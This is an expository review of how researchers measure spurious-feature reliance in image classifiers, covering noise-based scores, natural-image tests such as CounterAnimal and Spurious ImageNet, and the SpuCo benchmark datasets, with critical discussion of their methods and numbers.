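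The gain is hard to interpret because the training and the test use the same kind of noise in the same places. A network trained on images with noisy backgrounds may have learned only to tolerate noise there. RCS can't correct for this because it assumes that a model has one general level of noise tolerance. The penalty, which involves no noise, raised core accuracy by only 2.4 points and RCS by 0.01 when used alone.

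In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) tried similar training with random noise on other datasets and tested the networks on images without such noise. In one dataset, about half of the harmless skin lesions had a coloured patch beside them, which a network can use as a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 55.2% with noise training and 55.9% with ordinary training. In another, the task was to recognise diseased leaves, and the test replaced the background with a uniform colour. Noise training raised worst-group accuracy on this test from 54.8% to 64.5%. So this kind of training can reduce reliance on a background, but a better score under noise doesn't guarantee that it has.

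Heo and colleagues also measured RCS, on six classes of Salient ImageNet. A ResNet-18 scored 0.48 with ordinary training and 0.65 with the best of their methods, which used noise chosen to mislead the network and penalized sensitivity to the spurious region. The network's accuracy on images without noise fell from 96.4% to 94.6%.

### Does a drop in accuracy prove reliance?

Singla and colleagues state that if a model does not use the content of a region, adding noise there should have no effect. From this premise, it follows that if noise lowers accuracy, the model uses the content. The inference is valid, but the premise is doubtful because noise adds a new pattern to the image as well as hiding the original content. Neurons that respond to speckle could change a network's answer even if the original background had no influence on it.

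Some of the published results are hard to explain as a simple loss of information. Adding noise outside the core region raised the accuracy of two convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B4 by 4.0 points and ResNeXt-50 by 3.1 points. The noise may have hidden misleading backgrounds or affected the networks in some other way, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

A small drop in accuracy is also weak evidence that a model doesn't rely on a region. Singla and Feizi chose σ = 0.25 because the content stays recognisable, so a model that tolerates noise can still detect and use a cue such as water. In pictures of three-toed sloths, adding noise to a spurious region lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 64.6 points and that of ViT-B/32, a transformer, by only 4.6. The transformer may have relied less on the cue, or it may have been more robust to noise.

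#### Differences in tolerance

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 1,174 ready-made models tolerate noise over the whole picture. Tolerance depended on design details with no obvious connection to spurious cues. Transformers with larger patches did better, and according to the study's theory, doubling a patch's width cuts the noise energy that gets through by three quarters. CLIP's transformers were more fragile than transformers trained with labels. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way CLIP rescales pixel values, which can make a model up to 1.91 times as sensitive to a change in the picture as the rescaling common in other transformers. The same σ therefore disturbs some models more than others.

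RCS addresses this objection, but it only partly corrects for noise tolerance. When average accuracy under noise is above 50%, the denominator equals the sum of the error rates in the two tests, which includes mistakes the model makes without any noise. ConViT-B/16 lost 1.0 percentage point of accuracy to noise outside the core region and 3.8 points, almost four times as much, to noise on the core. Its RCS is still only 0.18, because it also misclassifies 5.2% of the original images and these errors count in both tests.

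Replacing the two error rates with the two drops in accuracy gives 0.58 for ConViT-B/16, 0.63 for ResNet-50 and 0.81 for Swin-S. Convolutional networks with ordinary training still tend to score higher than transformers on this measure, but the ranking of individual models changes. This measure is also flawed, because it exceeds 1 for networks whose accuracy improves when noise covers the background.

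A high RCS does not mean that a model can do without the background. ViT-T/16 has the highest RCS of any transformer, 0.52, but it lost 24.3 points to noise outside the core region, more than any of the other 41 models. Its RCS is still high because noise on the core region did even more damage, and RCS measures only the balance between the two.

The balance can also shift with the strength of the noise. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues tested models at seven noise levels, from σ = 0.12 to 0.82, on a dataset called RIVAL10. As the noise increased, ResNets' scores stayed about the same, while transformers' scores rose. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt by relying less on noisy backgrounds. Part of the rise may come from the formula, because mistakes that models make without noise count for less in the score as noise causes more new mistakes. In either case, comparing models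 only at σ = 0.25 may put transformers at a disadvantage.

The same study replaced backgrounds with plain grey, which removes their content without adding noise. Transformers did well on this test, while adversarially trained ResNets were among the models that lost the most accuracy. The finding about adversarial training is therefore less likely to be an artifact of the noise than the finding about transformers.

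#### Dependence on the masks

In the revised scores, everything outside the dilated core mask counts as spurious, including useful context, such as the flame of a match, and any part of the object that the masks miss. Dilating the masks covers more of the object, but it also takes in a strip of background next to the object, so a model that relies on this strip will appear to rely on the core.

The masks also come from a single convolutional network, a ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training. They mark the parts of an object that this network responds to, but a transformer might recognise the same object by other parts. Noise on those other parts would then lower the transformer's core accuracy even though it was using the object. This could favour convolutional networks. However, the network of this type among the 42 models scored only 0.31, less than most of the other convolutional networks,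 which counts against a simple advantage for models similar to the one that produced the masks.

Singla and colleagues reply that their main findings agree with those from RIVAL10, a dataset in which people outlined the objects by hand. It has about 26,000 pictures from 20 ImageNet classes, grouped into ten broader ones such as "bird" and "truck". On RIVAL10 too, adversarially trained ResNets scored well below ordinary ones, and transformers sometimes scored below ResNets when the noise was weak. Moayeri and colleagues got similar results after adjusting the noise for the size of the region.

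RIVAL10 is an imperfect check because each model needed a new final layer for the ten broader classes. Singla and colleagues point out that this changes how the model weighs its features, and that telling a bird from a truck may require fewer core features than telling one bird from another. Still, the RIVAL10 results show that the low scores after adversarial training don't depend on masks from one network.

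## Do natural images confirm what the noise tests show?

Researchers can avoid the problems of added noise by testing models on photographs that happen to include or lack a spurious cue, or by moving an object to a new background. These tests support the finding that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious cues, but not the finding that CLIP's transformers rely on them more than other models do. CLIP does well when the cues come from ImageNet, but badly when researchers selected the cues because they mislead CLIP.

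### Sorting a class's own pictures

Water is a spurious cue for otters, but some otter pictures show the animal on land. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues use this natural variation as a test. They take the neurons that Salient ImageNet's workers labelled spurious and treat each neuron's activation as a measure of how strongly its cue appears. A picture's **spuriosity** combines these measures. For a picture x of class c,

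spuriosity(x, c) = (1/|S(c)|) · Σ (r(i, x) − μ(i, c)) / σ(i, c)

where S(c) is the set of spurious neurons for the class, the sum runs over those neurons, r(i, x) is the activation of neuron i, and μ(i, c) and σ(i, c) are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. The subtraction and division put all the neurons on one scale. A picture that is one standard deviation above the mean on one neuron and three above on another has a spuriosity of 2.

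The **spurious gap** of a class is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked pictures minus its accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. These pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, which models don't normally train on, whereas the noise tests use pictures that models normally do train on.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues tested 89 models on the 357 classes with a spurious feature. Every model was less accurate on the low-ranked pictures, by 10 to 30 points on average. Part of this gap could have other causes, since otters on land may also be further away or harder to see. But one experiment suggests that the low-ranked pictures are not simply too hard. Retraining only the final layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training pictures per class cut the gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random pictures per class did not close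 the gap. So the networks could already detect much of what they needed to recognise an otter on land, but their final layers gave more weight to the usual scene.

The variance of the gaps was about three times as large between classes as between models. Classes with a large gap in one model also tended to have a large gap in another (average correlation 0.69). Wang, Moayeri and colleagues conclude that a model's biases depend more on its training data than on its training method. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because every model was tested on the same 20 pictures per class. A few blurred or badly labelled pictures would shift the gap in the same direction for all of them.

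To compare models, the study fitted a line that predicts accuracy on low-ranked pictures from accuracy on high-ranked ones. A model's **effective robustness** is its actual accuracy on low-ranked pictures minus the predicted accuracy. If the line predicts 60% and the model reaches 65%, its effective robustness is 5 points. Zero-shot CLIP models had the highest values and adversarially trained ResNets the lowest, while differences among the other types were small. (One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses these two, but the results and the appendix agree on the order given here.) CLIP's advantage shrank considerably when Wang, Moayeri and colleagues gave it a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels.

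### When a cue lowers accuracy

In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the spurious cue was present. The most striking case is "car wheel", where average accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-ranked pictures. The cue is the body of a car, which is a core feature of ImageNet's several car classes, so a picture that shows most of a car can lead a model to choose one of those classes instead. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues call this a collision of spurious features. It has many chances to occur, since 63.8% of the spurious features they studied are core features for some other class.

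Many of these errors are partly due to the labels. ImageNet gives each picture a single label, even if it shows several objects, so a model can be marked wrong for answering with the type of car when a picture of a whole car is labeled "car wheel". A later set of labels, ReaL, lists all the ImageNet classes that appear in a picture, and 14% of validation pictures have more than one. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, that share was 80% for the tenth of pictures with the strongest cues and 8% for the tenth with the weakest.

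Negative gaps can also cancel positive ones, so a model with a small average gap may still rely heavily on spurious cues. If its gap is 30 points in one class and −30 in another, the average is zero, although a spurious cue strongly affects its answers in both.

### The cue without the object

A more direct test is to show the model images without the object and check whether it still predicts the object's label. *Spurious Features Everywhere* does this with real photographs, such as bird feeders with no hummingbird. Its dataset, Spurious ImageNet, covers 100 classes, with one cue and 75 pictures for each. The candidates were the photographs in OpenImages, a public collection of nine million, that most strongly activated the pattern for a cue. A picture was kept only if two people agreed that it showed the cue without the object and at least two of four ImageNet classifiers still gave it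 the object's label.

The score is the AUC, which here is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of "hummingbird" to a random, ordinary test picture of a hummingbird than to a random picture of the cue alone. A model that ignores the cue should score close to 1.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.9% | 0.651 |
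| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| DeiT3-L (transformer) | ImageNet | 85.8% | 0.863 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Captioned pictures, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. Some of the cues, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, have their own classes in it, so a model trained on it can label a feeder as a feeder instead of a "hummingbird". This probably explains part of the improvement. Training on ImageNet afterwards undid some of the improvement, lowering a ConvNeXt-L's score from 0.943 to 0.910.

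A model can have a high AUC and still name an object that is absent. Suppose a model gives "hummingbird" a probability of 60% for every empty feeder and 99% for every real hummingbird. Its AUC is a perfect 1, yet it labels every feeder a hummingbird. AUC measures how well the model's probabilities separate the two kinds of picture, which is a weaker requirement than labelling both correctly.

The choice of pictures also affects the comparison between models. All four classifiers used to help select them were convolutional networks, so the dataset contains pictures that such networks in particular misclassify. This could explain why transformers trained on the same data score slightly better.

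Spurious ImageNet and the spuriosity rankings both found cues that lead classifiers to mistake one class for another. Jets of water appear more often in ImageNet's pictures of fireboats than in its pictures of fountains, and classifiers label many fountains "fireboat". Sometimes this happens even when the object is plainly in view. For example, all of the classifiers labelled a picture of bees on a feeder "hummingbird".

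### Animals on unusual backgrounds

All the cues so far come from ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that such cues make CLIP look better than it is, because CLIP learned from other data with its own accidental correlations. They built CounterAnimal to find CLIP's own cues. For each animal, they collected 300 to 800 photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then measured one CLIP model's accuracy on each background and kept the animals for which it varied by more than 5 points. Photographs with the best background became the animal's "easy" group, and those with the worst became its "hard" group. CounterAnimal has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

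The model that selected the groups recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Overall, accuracy fell from the easy groups to the hard ones by 30.2 points for this model and by between 9.4 and 24.2 points for 20 other CLIP models. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data had smaller drops, but more data alone did not reliably help. Models trained on ImageNet were less affected by the change of background than CLIP models.

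That last comparison favours the ImageNet models, because Wang, Lin and colleagues split pictures by background and kept the groups on which a CLIP model did worst. They did this to capture CLIP's weaknesses, but the same method would find a large drop for whichever model was used to choose the groups, and a somewhat smaller one for related models. The data can therefore show that CLIP models share these weaknesses, but not that they generally rely on backgrounds more than other models do.

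The backgrounds may also explain only a small part of the drop. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) traces CLIP's errors to parts of the picture. Its method groups similar patches, blocks the model's access to one group at a time and measures how much the match between picture and label weakens. An error counts as background-driven if the patches that matter most for the wrong label lie on the background. A CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% of the errors on easy pictures and 7.3% of those on hard pictures were background-driven. Background-driven errors therefore rose from about 2.0% of easy pictures to 3.4% of hard ones, which accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point difference. More often, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

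This probably understates the influence of backgrounds. A model might label a polar bear on grass a brown bear because of the grass, but the method would not count the error as background-driven if most of the evidence for "bear" lay on the animal. But another approach also suggests that backgrounds are only part of the cause. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with a technique that isolates the object before classification. For two of the larger models, the gaps were about 10 and 6 points with or without the background. The technique should have removed most of the background's influence, so the hard pictures must also be harder in other ways, perhaps because a vulture in a tree has a different pose from a vulture in flight.

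### Moving the object

*Noise or Signal* (2020) introduced ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a new background. In one version, the background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other it comes from a picture of a random class. The **background gap** is the difference in accuracy between the two. Both versions are edited the same way, so the effect of the editing itself should largely cancel out. Models could often identify the class from the background alone, and they misclassified objects whose background pointed to another class. More accurate models tended to rely on backgrounds less.

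In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) added object size and position to this kind of test. To build their dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, they cut a rectangle around the object in each ImageNet picture, filled the hole with plausible scenery, and pasted the object back at one of three sizes. They placed it in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or a random one. The table gives accuracy for centred objects, first on their own background and then on a random one. The large objects fill a quarter of the picture and the small ones a sixteenth.

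| Model | Unedited pictures | Large object: own, random | Small object: own, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 85.9% | 79.8%, 67.4% | 59.6%, 20.2% |
| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 76.1% | 65.9%, 46.6% | 38.6%, 8.7% |
| ResNet-50, heavy augmentation | 80.3% | 72.9%, 45.1% | 49.1%, 13.2% |
| ViT-B from CLIP, fine-tuned | 81.9% | 71.3%, 46.4% | 44.8%, 7.2% |
| MViTv2 (transformer) | 83.8% | 70.5%, 48.0% | 41.4%, 5.4% |
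| Hiera (transformer) | 84.5% | 74.1%, 47.3% | 49.5%, 4.6% |

Shrinking an object lowers accuracy even on its own background, and it also makes the background matter more. For ConvNeXt-B, a random background lowered accuracy by 12 points when the object was large and by 39 when it was small. Moving the object to the corner usually lowered accuracy less than shrinking it did. These results fit the earlier observation that classes whose features all looked spurious tend to have small, off-centre objects.

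The ranking of the models depends on whether one counts the points of accuracy they lose or the share they keep. With small objects, ConvNeXt-B loses the most points of the convolutional networks, but it also starts with the highest accuracy among them. It keeps 34% of its accuracy when the background changes, compared with 23% and 27% for the ResNets and between 9% and 16% for the transformers. This gives some support to the noise tests' finding that transformers rely more on surroundings. The evidence is less clear with large objects, where the heavily augmented ResNet keeps 62% of its accuracy, slightly less than any of the transformers in the table. Augmentation means altering the training pictures, for example by erasing parts or blending two together. It raised the ResNet's accuracy on unedited pictures by 4 points but lowered its accuracy on large objects in the corner of a random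 background by 10. That fits Singla and colleagues' conjecture that heavy alterations teach a network to use the rest of the image.

The pasted rectangles are a weakness of this dataset because they have visible edges and include a strip of the old background, which blends into the object's own scenery but clashes with a random background. ImageNet-9 avoids much of this problem because both versions use a background from another picture. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) studies how recognition declines with semantic distance, or difference in meaning. It uses a different control, placing cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or patterned noise to measure how well models recognise them without a scene.

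Agarwal and colleagues built their dataset, COVAR, with an image-editing model instead of cutting and pasting. It puts objects from 33 classes on 20 kinds of background and varies size, viewpoint and other properties. They tested 18 CLIP-type models, including some from the newer SigLIP 2 family. For most models, shrinking the object roughly doubled the share of errors driven by the background. The total number of errors also rose, so background-driven errors grew even more as a share of all pictures. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, they went from about 7% of pictures to 25%.

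Newer training reduced overall errors more than it reduced background-driven errors. A SigLIP 2 model misclassified 36% of the pictures with new backgrounds, while an older SigLIP model of the same size, with lower-resolution input, misclassified 43%. Both made background-driven errors on about 7% of all pictures. Smaller patches reduced reliance on backgrounds in two of the model families that Agarwal and colleagues tested, but not in OpenAI's models, although the paper concludes that the benefit is consistent. On the pictures with new backgrounds, OpenAI's models made background-driven errors 15.6% of the time with small patches and 14.0% with large ones.

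### Does CLIP rely more on spurious cues?

In the noise tests, CLIP's transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity of 42 models. The spuriosity rankings give a nearly opposite result. Both use the same spurious neurons from Salient ImageNet, so the difference probably comes from the method, not the cues. CLIP's poor tolerance of noise and its errors on unaltered pictures both lower its score in the noise test. Even under noise, CLIP was not always the most sensitive to a particular cue. For loggerhead turtles, Singla and colleagues found that noise on one background cue lowered a CLIP transformer's accuracy by 53.8 points and an ordinary ResNet-50's by 73.8.

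Other evidence suggests that CLIP handles ImageNet's cues fairly well. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well CLIP models separate real examples of a class from misleading pictures. The tests included 50 cues from the Spurious ImageNet team. CLIP did better than linear classifiers. It did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with pictures that contain writing.

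The result reverses on CounterAnimal, whose backgrounds were chosen using a CLIP model. In each case, the models that do worst resemble the one used to help choose the cues. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue from theory that CLIP's training objective gives no special protection against spurious features, and they found none when they fine-tuned CLIP on artificial cues. If they are right, CLIP does well on ImageNet's cues mainly because it learned from different data, in which those cues are less closely tied to the labels. CLIP becomes less robust after training on ImageNet's labels, which fits this explanation. A fair overall comparison would need cues chosen without using either kind of model. Hard-Spurious-ImageNet comes closest, but its tests include only one CLIP model, which had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

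The evidence against adversarial training is more consistent. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest effective robustness in the spuriosity rankings and the lowest scores on Spurious ImageNet. Both tests used an adversarially trained network to find their cues, so the same selection effect could exaggerate the result. That effect can't explain the similar findings on RIVAL10, where people outlined the objects by hand.

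## How do the SpuCo datasets build in a known shortcut?

The tests described so far look for cues in existing photographs, and the network used to find the cues can affect which models appear to rely on them. For the SpuCo datasets, researchers instead chose each cue in advance and assembled training pictures in which it nearly always accompanies one label. They then trained networks on these pictures and tested the networks on other pictures in which the cue does not help predict the label.

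SpuCo is a Python package from Baharan Mirzasoleiman's research group at the University of California, Los Angeles. It contains datasets, an evaluation routine and mitigation methods, which train or retrain a model to rely less on spurious features. According to SpuCo's *Overview*, each dataset records the value of the cue for every picture, so the software can sort pictures into groups. SpuCo's test sets contain the same number of pictures from every group, because a random test set might contain none from a rare group. The evaluation routine can also measure how well a model identifies the cue, although a model may detect a cue without relying on it.

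Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced SpuCoMNIST and SpuCoAnimals in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*. They later retitled the paper *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, rewrote most of the text, dropped SpuCoMNIST and added SpuCoSun. The SpuCo package still includes all three datasets. The SpuCoMNIST results and the accuracies for the eight SpuCoAnimals groups come from the original version, and the SpuCoSun results come from the rewritten one.

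### SpuCoMNIST: digits on coloured backgrounds

SpuCoMNIST adds colour behind the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. In the published experiments, the digits form five classes (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). Each class has its own colour, which appears in 99.5% of its training pictures, and the other 0.5% have other classes' colours. The digit is the core feature and the colour is the spurious one. The five classes and five colours combine to make 25 groups, of which 20 are rare.

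Users can change how easy the colour is to learn. One control sets the number of coloured pixels, from all 784 in the 28-by-28 picture down to 16 or 4. Another keeps the number at 49 and scatters the pixels at random within a square. If the square is 7 by 7, the pixels fill it, so the patch always has the same shape and position. If it is 28 by 28, they can fall anywhere in the picture. Users can also give some pictures a wrong label or add noise to some of the digits.

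Joshi and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, in the ordinary way under six conditions:

| Coloured pixels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (whole background) | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.001 |
| 16 | 66.0% | 89.9% | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 97.0% | 98.7% | 0.001 |
| 49, in a 7-by-7 square | 44.6% | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| 49, in a 14-by-14 square | 44.3% | 99.8% | 0.01 |
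| 49, in a 28-by-28 square | 86.4% | 95.1% | 0.0001 |

A rule based only on colour would get only the 0.5% of pictures with unusual colours wrong. With a fully coloured background, the network's score exactly matched that rule's. Random guessing would get about 20% right in every group, and the network did worse than that on the rare pictures because their colours usually went with a different class.

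A network that scores 0% may still have learned something about the digits. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on pictures that joined a core image to a spurious one. Even when worst-group accuracy was 0%, they could recover the core feature from the network's internal representation.

Average accuracy barely reflects these differences. When the colour shrank from the whole background to a fixed patch of 49 pixels, worst-group accuracy rose by almost 45 points, while average accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

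#### When a network adopts a cue

Colour matches the label in 99.5% of the training pictures under every condition, so the strength of the correlation cannot explain why the results differ. Joshi and colleagues conclude that networks rely more on a cue when it is easier to learn, either because it is larger or because it varies less. Similarly, in Murali and colleagues' experiment with clothes, the network used handwritten digits as a shortcut but hardly used airplanes and cars. SpuCoMNIST adds intermediate cases, in which the network relies partly on the cue but still classifies many of the rare pictures correctly.

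Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, attribute reliance on shortcuts to the order in which networks learn features. Networks learn easier features first, meaning those with a lower ratio of noise to signal. On a similar set of coloured digits, the network's output depended almost entirely on colour for the first two passes through the training data. Once colour gives the right answer for nearly every training picture, the network has little error left to reduce by learning the digits.

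The results for scattered pixels are harder to interpret. Worst-group accuracy stayed the same when the square grew from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14, then nearly doubled when it grew to 28 by 28. But Joshi and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each condition. The learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, was 100 times lower for the largest square than for the other two, so some of the jump may come from the lower learning rate.

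The 16-pixel result has a similar problem. Its learning rate was a tenth of that used for 784 and 4 pixels, and its average accuracy was lower and less stable, with a spread of 7 points between runs. The comparison between 784 and 4 pixels is more reliable, since both used the same learning rate and their worst-group accuracies differ by 97 points.

#### Wrong labels and noisy digits

Joshi and colleagues tested noise only with the fully coloured background. They gave up to 0.1% of the pictures a wrong label and, in separate runs, added noise to up to 20% of the digits. Ordinary training still scored 0.0% on the worst group and 99.5% on average. They say the average did not change because the colour is enough to classify the usual pictures. The worst-group score could not have fallen lower, so these runs do not show how noise would affect a network that made some use of the digits.

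Mislabelling even 0.1% of the pictures can affect a mitigation method that gives extra weight to rare groups. A picture of a 0 in its usual colour that is mislabelled as a 2 looks like a rare picture of a 2. With 0.1% of labels wrong at random, such mistakes would make up about a sixth of the pictures that appear to belong to rare groups. SpuCo therefore also records the groups based on the correct labels.

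### SpuCoAnimals: photographs from ImageNet

For a more realistic test, Joshi and colleagues wanted photographs with natural backgrounds, and enough of them to train a network from scratch. They could not train one successfully from scratch on Waterbirds, which is much smaller. SpuCoAnimals has 42,000 unedited training photographs from ImageNet. Its four classes are landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, which combine 59 of ImageNet's bird classes and about 110 of its dog breeds.

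In the training pictures, landbirds usually appear on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. Each class has 10,000 pictures with its usual background and 500 with the opposite one. CLIP sorted the pictures by background, comparing each one with short captions such as "grass background". For birds, the keywords "grass", "forest" and "tree" counted as land, and "lake", "river", "sea" and "ocean" as water. For dogs, "bed", "couch" and "floor" counted as indoors, and "grass", "park" and "road" as outdoors.

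The test set has 500 pictures in each of the eight groups. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch in the ordinary way had these accuracies:

| Class | Usual background | Other background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 78.8% (land) | 33.2% (water) | 45.6 points |
| Waterbirds | 86.3% (water) | 12.5% (land) | 73.8 |
| Small dogs | 89.9% (indoors) | 8.3% (outdoors) | 81.6 |
| Big dogs | 78.9% (outdoors) | 10.2% (indoors) | 68.7 |

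Three of the four rare groups scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Small dogs outdoors had the lowest accuracy, but the results for both rare bird groups varied by about 10 points between runs, so waterbirds on land could easily be the worst group in another run. (The paper also reports a worst-group accuracy of 9.5% and an average of 84.6%. These figures don't quite fit the accuracies by group, so they probably come from different runs.)

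The rewritten paper reports much less severe results for ordinary training on the same dataset, 39.0% on the worst group and 75.8% on average. Joshi and colleagues had switched to a ResNet-50 from CLIP and trained only its final projection layer. They avoided networks pretrained on ImageNet because these might already have been trained on some of the same pictures. A worst-group score on SpuCoAnimals therefore means little unless the reader knows which network was used and how it was trained.

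#### Pugs and bustards

Joshi and colleagues attribute the differences between birds and dogs to how easy each class's core and spurious features are to learn. They did not measure this directly, and the class definitions may also play a part. They describe the small dogs as toy breeds but include the Ibizan hound, which is fairly tall, and they class the pug, the French bulldog and the affenpinscher as big dogs. They also class the bustard as a waterbird, although it lives on dry grassland.

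A network that judged a dog's size perfectly would get such pictures wrong. These errors also won't be spread evenly over the groups. Pugs are often photographed indoors and bustards on land, so both are probably overrepresented in their classes' rare groups. This would lower accuracy there even in a network that ignored the background. The labels may therefore account for some of each gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of a gap as large as 69 or 74 points. The paper's heatmaps also show the network responding mainly to the background in the pictures chosen as examples.

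#### What counts as a background

The rewritten paper lists how many pictures CLIP matched to each keyword. Of the 10,000 big dogs outdoors, 9,222 matched "grass", as did 472 of the 500 small dogs outdoors. Grass was also the most common background for both groups of birds on land, matching 7,441 of the 10,000 landbirds and 469 of the 500 waterbirds. The dataset's two planned correlations therefore share a cue, because grass appears with both landbirds and big dogs.

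The water backgrounds differ more between classes. Rivers are the background for 44% of the landbirds on water but only 10% of the waterbirds, most of which are on lakes or the sea. A network that associates waterbirds mainly with lakes and open water might be less likely to misclassify a landbird beside a river. This could be one reason landbirds on water had the highest accuracy of the four rare groups.

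SpuCo also offers the two halves of the dataset separately, as SpuCoBirds and SpuCoDogs. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) uses the dog half under the name SpuCo Dogs. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) also uses only the dog half but calls it SpuCoAnimals, so its scores are not comparable with scores on the full four-class dataset.

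### SpuCoSun: objects in front of scenes

In SpuCoSun, the background is the core feature and the object in front of it is the spurious one. The task is to classify scenes as recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure. The scenes come from SUN397, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of places. Each class has its own category of object, and there are two versions of the dataset:

| Scene | Usual category of object | Objects in the slowly learned version | Object in the quickly learned version |
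|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational | Sports equipment | Basketball, golf ball, tennis ball | Golf ball |
| Residential | Fruit and vegetables | Pumpkin, watermelon, broccoli | Watermelon |
| Cultural | Baked goods | Muffin, bagel, pretzel | Bagel |
| Infrastructure | Containers | Waste container, can, barrel | Barrel |

Joshi and colleagues used a diffusion model, which generates images from text, to make pictures of each object on a black background. They cut out the object with Segment Anything, a program that outlines objects in images, and shrank it to fit a square of 112 by 112 pixels. They then pasted it into the middle of a scene of 224 by 224 pixels, so the object's square covers a quarter of the picture.

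Each of the four scene classes can appear with any of the four object categories, so there are 16 groups. In the training set, 98.5% of the images in each class contain its usual object category, and 0.5% contain each of the other three.

#### Quickly and slowly learned cues

A network picks up a **quickly learned cue** early in training, usually because the cue varies little. A **slowly learned cue** varies more and takes longer to learn. The two versions of SpuCoSun use the same scenes and differ only in the objects, so researchers can study the speed of learning separately from most other properties of the data. Joshi and colleagues confirmed that the network learned the single objects faster than the varied ones. It still learned both faster than the scenes, so both could serve as shortcuts.

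With ordinary training, the quickly learned cue lowered worst-group accuracy slightly more than the slowly learned one. A ResNet-50 from CLIP scored 21.9% with the quickly learned cue and 29.3% with the slowly learned one, while a vision transformer from CLIP scored 38.6% and 47.8%. Average accuracy was between 96% and 98% in all four cases. The difference between the cues is in the same direction as in SpuCoMNIST but much smaller, perhaps because three kinds of ball are still quite easy to recognise.

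The package calls the two versions SpuCoSun Easy and SpuCoSun Hard. "Easy" means the cue is easy to learn, and ordinary training scores lower on that version. The names do match the difficulty for mitigation methods that infer the groups from a network's early behaviour, because these methods have more trouble with a slowly learned cue.

#### Is the scene still recognisable?

A large object in the middle of a picture might lower accuracy simply by hiding the scene. To check this, Joshi and colleagues replaced the central square of every picture with a blank and retrained the ResNet-50. Its accuracy was at least 71.3% in every group, compared with at least 82.8% for the original scenes with no object or blank.

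Hidden scenery alone therefore can't explain the 42-point difference between 71.3% and the 29.3% with slowly learned objects. The outer part of the picture contains enough information to do much better, but the network didn't fully use it when it could learn an easier rule based on the objects. This control makes SpuCoSun's scores easier to interpret than those for SpuCoAnimals, because no similar test shows how well a network could do on SpuCoAnimals without the correlation.

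#### How many training pictures?

The rewritten paper is inconsistent about the size of SpuCoSun's training set. The text gives 28,092 pictures per class, but a table lists 28,092 in the same row as the total of 42,000 for SpuCoAnimals, which suggests that 28,092 is also a total. The package's description gives no count.

The figure of 28,092 is almost certainly the total number of pictures, not the number in each class. Four classes of that size would need 112,368 pictures, but SUN397 has only 108,754, according to *EnTri* (2023), a study of scene recognition. Joshi and colleagues could have reached the larger number only by using some pictures more than once. With 28,092 pictures in total, each class has 7,023 and each rare group has about 35. The per-class reading would give about 140 per rare group, so the network had far fewer examples that contradicted the shortcut than the text implies.

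### How realistic are the datasets?

SpuCoAnimals uses real photographs, but a program called CLIP sorted them into groups. Neither version of the paper reports that people checked the group labels. Even a low error rate can leave a rare group with many mislabeled pictures. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 waterbird pictures show water and 500 show land, and that CLIP mislabels 2% of each kind. It would label 680 pictures as land, and 190 of them, or 28%, would show water.

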